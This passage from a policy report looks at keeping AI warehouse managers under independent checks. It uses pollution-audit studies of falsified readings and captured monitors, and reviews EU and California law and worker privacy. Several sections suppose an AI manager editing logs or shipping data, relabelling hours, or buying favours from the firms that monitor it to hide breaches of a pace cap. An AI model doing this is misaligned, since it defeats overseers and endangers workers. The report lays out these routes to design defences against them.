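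For warehouses, a regulator or an insurers' association could hold the pool. Each operator would pay in according to the hours its staff work, and the body holding the pool would assign the clinic, the survey firm and the observers by lot. A second interviewer can easily check the survey by phoning a fifth of the workers again. Checking an observer requires sending two people to the same shift, without telling either about the other, because the shift can't be repeated. Checking a fifth of the 119 shadowed shifts in the earlier example would add 24 observer shifts, or about $12,000 a year.

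The experiment has two limitations. Plants knew the audit dates in advance under both systems, so they could still run their filters harder on those days. The regulator was also already punishing polluters, and had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study, so accurate readings might achieve much less where nobody acts on them. Still, the results led the regulator to require random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page by J-PAL, the four economists' research network.

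### Automatic readings, and buying the firm that takes them

Another remedy is to automate the reporting. In China, local officials used to report the air-pollution figures by which their superiors judged them. The central government then installed monitors that sent their readings automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after each switch. Installing a monitor does not make the air dirtier, so any sudden jump in the figures had to come from the reporting.

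Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. The estimated change was an increase in more than 70 percent of the cities and was statistically significant in 33 of them, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters. Apparently they had been taking fewer precautions than they would have with honest figures. Likewise, a picker who sees a falsely low injury rate may lift boxes that she would otherwise leave for two people.

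An operator that replaces supervisors' tallies with a light beam should expect a similar jump. If the recorded pace rises in the first week, the old tallies may have been too low, and the AI manager may have changed nothing. Running both counts side by side for a month would let the operator tell the difference.

Automatic air monitors can still measure only the air that reaches them. Some local officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, sometimes removing it when the readings became implausibly low. This is level 3 access, as it would be if a warehouse had pickers pass items around the light beam.

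In 2016 the central government handed nearly all the stations it controlled to six private firms. It chose and paid the firms, and none of them ran stations in its home city. This resembles the Gujarat remedy, but *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a working paper by Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), found that cities began to buy other goods and services from the firms that monitored them. The chance that a city had given its monitor such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

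After cities signed these contracts, their stations' pollution readings fell, but satellite measurements showed no change. The cities also took fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of any improvement from the reform in these cities.

The contracts may have an innocent explanation, since all six firms were major suppliers of environmental equipment and a city may simply have bought from the one it knew. That doesn't explain why the stations' readings then fell without a matching change in the satellite data, though satellites measure local air less precisely. The evidence is strong enough to justify a rule that whoever runs a monitor should sell nothing else to the operator during the contract or for a few years afterwards. A gate maker that also hopes to sell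 the warehouse 500 scanners has a reason to give it favourable readings. The rule may deter bidders, as Fisman and colleagues suspect it would have in China, so the pool might have to pay more.

An AI manager could create these ties itself if it handles purchasing. An agent with a corporate credit card, such as Luna, could hire the technicians who maintain the gate for extra work. The manager should therefore not be allowed to spend money with any firm that monitors it.

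### Power plants and satellites

A second reading can show that the first is false even when nobody knows how it was falsified. In July 2014, existing coal-fired power plants in China had to meet stricter limits on sulphur dioxide. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of gas in most regions, and to 50 in crowded and heavily polluted "key regions". Instruments in the plants' chimneys recorded the concentration every hour.

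*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared these records with NASA satellite measurements of the air within 35 kilometres of each plant. It used 35 plants that each had at least half the generating capacity in that area, to limit interference from other power plants.

| New limit | Change in the plants' own records | Change in the satellite data |
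|---|---|---|
| 200 mg per cubic metre | Down 32.5% | Down 20.8% |
| 50 mg per cubic metre | Down 50.9% | No detectable change |

(The study measures changes in logarithms, which overstates large falls. The 50.9 percent corresponds to an actual fall of about 40 percent.)

The satellite data would normally show a smaller fall than the plants' records, because they include sulphur dioxide from every source in the area. Where the limit was less strict, the fall they showed was 64 percent as large as the one in the plants' records. At that ratio, they would have shown a fall of about 33 percent in the key regions. With its margin of error, the satellite estimate is consistent with a fall of at most about 19 percent, so noise in the satellite data probably can't explain the whole gap. But only about a fifth of the observations came from key regions, and the estimate from the plants' records is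 imprecise too.

Karplus and colleagues call manipulation plausible but don't claim to have proved it. A plant could also have moved production to boilers that had no instrument, which would lower the recorded concentration without anyone falsifying data. In the key regions, reported compliance improved substantially after gaps of a few weeks in the records, during which plants said their pollution controls weren't working properly. The penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit, which, as with injury reports, can make it cheaper to hide a problem than to prevent it.

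The satellite is much cruder than an instrument inside a chimney, but the plants couldn't influence it. A rough second measure can therefore be very useful to an operator if the AI manager can't influence it. The operator should first check the sites where the pace cap reduces output most, because the discrepancy in China appeared where the new limit was hardest to meet.

### Checking the gate against shipments

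A warehouse already has a rough second measure in its shipments. Suppose that in the warehouse with 200 pickers, the gate's log shows nobody above 216 picks an hour all quarter. The sales records show 27 million items shipped, all of them picked by hand in the 108,000 hours worked:

*average pace = 27,000,000 ÷ 108,000 = 250 an hour*

*most picks the log could show = 216 × 108,000 = 23,328,000*

*missing picks = 27,000,000 − 23,328,000 = 3,672,000*

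Either the gate has missed at least 3.7 million picks, or people worked hours that nobody recorded. At 216 picks an hour, 27 million picks take 125,000 hours, which is 17,000 more than were recorded, or 85 extra minutes per shift. Even if all the pickers had worked through both half-hour breaks, 25 of those minutes would remain unexplained.

Harmless explanations for a gap between items shipped and picks logged need to be ruled out first. A six-pack may be one pick in the gate's log and six items on the invoice. Goods shipped in early January may have left the shelves in December, and whole pallets may go out by forklift without being picked. The operator can allow for this by tracking the ratio of items shipped to picks logged. If the ratio stays near 1.02 while an outside engineer tests the gate every month, and later climbs to 1.16, as in this example, ordinary counting differences are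 unlikely to be the cause.

Shipment counts are hard to falsify because other people keep their own records of shipments. Customers complain about items that don't arrive, carriers bill for each parcel, and the operator's accountants need the sales to match the money received. To hide the gap, somebody would have to remove about 14 percent of the items from the sales records and still collect payment for them. An AI manager might be able to edit the warehouse's shipping database, so whoever checks the counts should use the sales ledger and the carriers' bills.

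The hours are easier to manipulate. Adding 17,000 false hours would bring the average down to exactly 216. If the check uses paid hours from payroll, those hours would cost $340,000 at a hypothetical wage of $20, which is a reasonable deterrent. It is cheaper for a manager that assigns duties to relabel real hours. It can record an afternoon of unloading trucks as picking, which adds hours to the calculation without adding picks. The check should include a version that counts the paid hours of everyone on the warehouse floor, because moving hours between job titles doesn't change that total. That version would reveal a change from one quarter to the next, but it could not show a breach of the cap by itself.

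An average of 250 picks an hour means that some people exceeded the cap of 216, but it doesn't show who they were. If nobody can sustain more than 333 picks an hour (3,000 in a shift), that average also means that at least 29 percent of the hours were above the cap.

An average below the cap is weaker evidence, because very different conditions can produce it:

| What happened | Average pace | Does the site pass? |
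|---|---|---|
| Everyone picked 210 an hour | 210 | Yes |
| Half the pickers did 280 an hour and half did 140 | 210 | Yes |
| Everyone did 205 for eleven weeks and 300 for one | 213 | Yes |

Weekly totals would reveal the third pattern, although they are less exact because goods picked on Friday may ship on Monday. The second pattern would appear only in a count for each person. The shipment check can show that the gate's log is wrong, but a site that passes the check still needs the gate.

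The same method works for weight. Carriers often record the weight of each parcel, so the operator can divide total kilograms by total hours, after allowing for packaging. This would show if a manager had given hand pickers heavier goods while keeping the number of picks under the cap, but only if the warehouse's total weight also rose. If the manager had only moved heavy goods from the hoist to the hand pickers, that total would stay the same, and the checker would need separate figures for each station.

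Somebody other than the operator should make the comparison, because the operator loses money if the result leads to a stricter gate. The outside body that matches the injury lists could do the calculation in a few minutes, using only the number of items, the total hours and the gate's total.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive has the most detailed rules on automated management. It requires digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, to evaluate the effects of their automated systems with workers' representatives at least every two years. Platforms must employ enough people with the training and authority to override automated decisions, and may not punish them for doing so. Only a human may decide to suspend or terminate a worker's account.

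The directive's safety rules address pace most closely. For workers with an employment relationship, platforms must assess and take steps to prevent the risks of accidents and of ergonomic and psychological harm from their automated systems. They may not use those systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health. The directive sets no numerical limit, so a court would have to decide whether 266 picks an hour was undue pressure.

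Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Spain already has a narrower rule that requires delivery platforms to tell workers about AI systems that may affect their working conditions.

The directive does not protect most warehouse workers. In the 2026 policy blueprint *Regulating AI at Work*, Adams-Prassl points out that the directive covers only people who work for digital labour platforms and leaves traditional workers exposed to the same harms.

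The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employers too. It classes as high-risk most AI systems that allocate work based on personal behaviour or that monitor and evaluate workers. Developers of these systems must provide for human oversight and automatic logs, and employers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties have not started. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the start date for employment systems to 2 December 2027.

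Adams-Prassl describes the Act as product-safety legislation that checks the technology but not how an employer uses it over time, and that gives individuals few meaningful rights. The Act may also miss some management software, because not all of it meets the Act's definition of AI. For example, a quota program that applies fixed rules written by people could fall outside the definition, even though it can set a harmful pace as easily as an AI agent can.

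A California law of September 2026 deals with dismissals that an employer leaves to AI alone. Such a rule would have changed little at Andon Market, where people reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried out the dismissal. It also adds a person at the end of the process. If the AI manager kept the records of pace and lateness, the reviewer may be reading level 4 data, and even a careful review won't reveal what the manager left out.

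| Law | Who it covers | Main duty | Requires a monitor that the managing system can't read or alter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | People working through digital platforms | Evaluation, human oversight and safety assessment | No |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Workers under most AI management systems, from December 2027 | Logs and human oversight | No |
| California, September 2026 | Workers facing dismissal | Limits on dismissal by AI alone | No sign of one |

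The directive requires platforms to give people who work through them a private way to contact each other and their representatives, and it bars platforms from monitoring those conversations. This keeps the manager from reading complaints made there, but it doesn't give anyone an independent count of the work. The AI Act's cybersecurity rule covers outsiders who try to interfere with an AI system, but not a system that can edit its own log.

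Adams-Prassl's eight proposals don't include independent monitors either, but one of them would help with comparisons. It would give worker representatives a continuous, machine-readable feed of the data that the employer's system holds on individuals who consent. A union could then compare the gate's log with its members' memories or step counts. The records would still come from the employer, so the union would need some outside figure to check them against.

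European law already requires truck operators to fit tachographs and forbids tampering with them, so a mandatory pace recorder would not be a radical change. A legislature could start with less by requiring any employer with an AI manager to keep one count of work on a system the manager cannot access, and to send quarterly totals of items and hours to the safety regulator.

### When monitoring harms the workers

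Workers may reasonably object that they are already monitored enough. The safeguards in this report would add a log of every pick, matched medical records and an occasional undercover colleague. Adams-Prassl warns that constant data collection at work invades privacy, causes stress and gives employers more bargaining power, because they learn much about workers while workers know little about the system. He also cites productivity applications, some using wearable devices, that have led to more intense work and unsafe practices. A safety programme could cause the same harms if a supervisor got hold of its data.

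The gate's log can put workers at risk even when it records information the AI manager already collects, such as picks per hour. A second copy can leak, and someone who wants to discipline a slow picker would find the gate's log more convincing than the manager's because it is more accurate.

It is better to begin with measures that don't identify anyone, such as the shipment check, which uses only three totals. If the totals agree, the outside body has less reason to look further that quarter. If they differ by 16 percent, it can ask for figures by team, and open individual records only for teams where the gap persists. The gate has to count each person's picks to enforce the cap, but it can delete the detail after a few weeks, once the period for disputes and checks has passed. Starting with totals will miss some workers above the cap at a site where the average looks fine, so random observation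 and the injury data would have to find them.

Some kinds of monitoring should be off limits however useful they might be. Adams-Prassl would ban monitoring in bathrooms and other private spaces, during breaks, and in private conversations, particularly with worker representatives. These bans should also apply to monitoring meant to protect workers. The AI Act forbids most systems that infer workers' emotions, but it doesn't count pain and tiredness as emotions, so its ban wouldn't stop an operator from pointing a camera at pickers' faces to look for pain. Asking pickers whether anything hurts is less intrusive and would probably be more informative.

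Strict privacy rules could also restrict the safeguards by accident. Adams-Prassl defines algorithmic management broadly enough to include a release gate, because the gate collects data on work and uses it to affect working conditions. Under his proposal, the operator could not rely on workers' consent or its own legitimate interests to justify the gate. It would have to show, for instance, that the gate was necessary to meet a legal obligation. Since no law sets a warehouse pace cap, the operator would probably have to rely on its general duty to keep people safe, and the Washington cases show how hard it can be to establish what that duty requires. A law that adopted his proposal should state that protective limits on pace qualify.

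Workers should have a say in what the monitors record. Adams-Prassl gives the example of BT Group, a British telecommunications company, whose engineers helped develop the software that would assign their repair jobs. The engineers kept some influence over their schedules, and the company still got the savings it wanted. Pickers might accept a count of items but reject video, or prefer a phone survey to an undercover colleague. Their representatives could also hold a veto over any new use of the data, which would make it harder for managers to use a safety log to score performance.

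In some jobs, these measures will not be enough. If the only way to find out whether an AI manager is hurting workers is to film them all day, the monitoring may be worse for them than a human supervisor would be. The operator can then stop rewarding the manager for speed or stop letting it set the pace.
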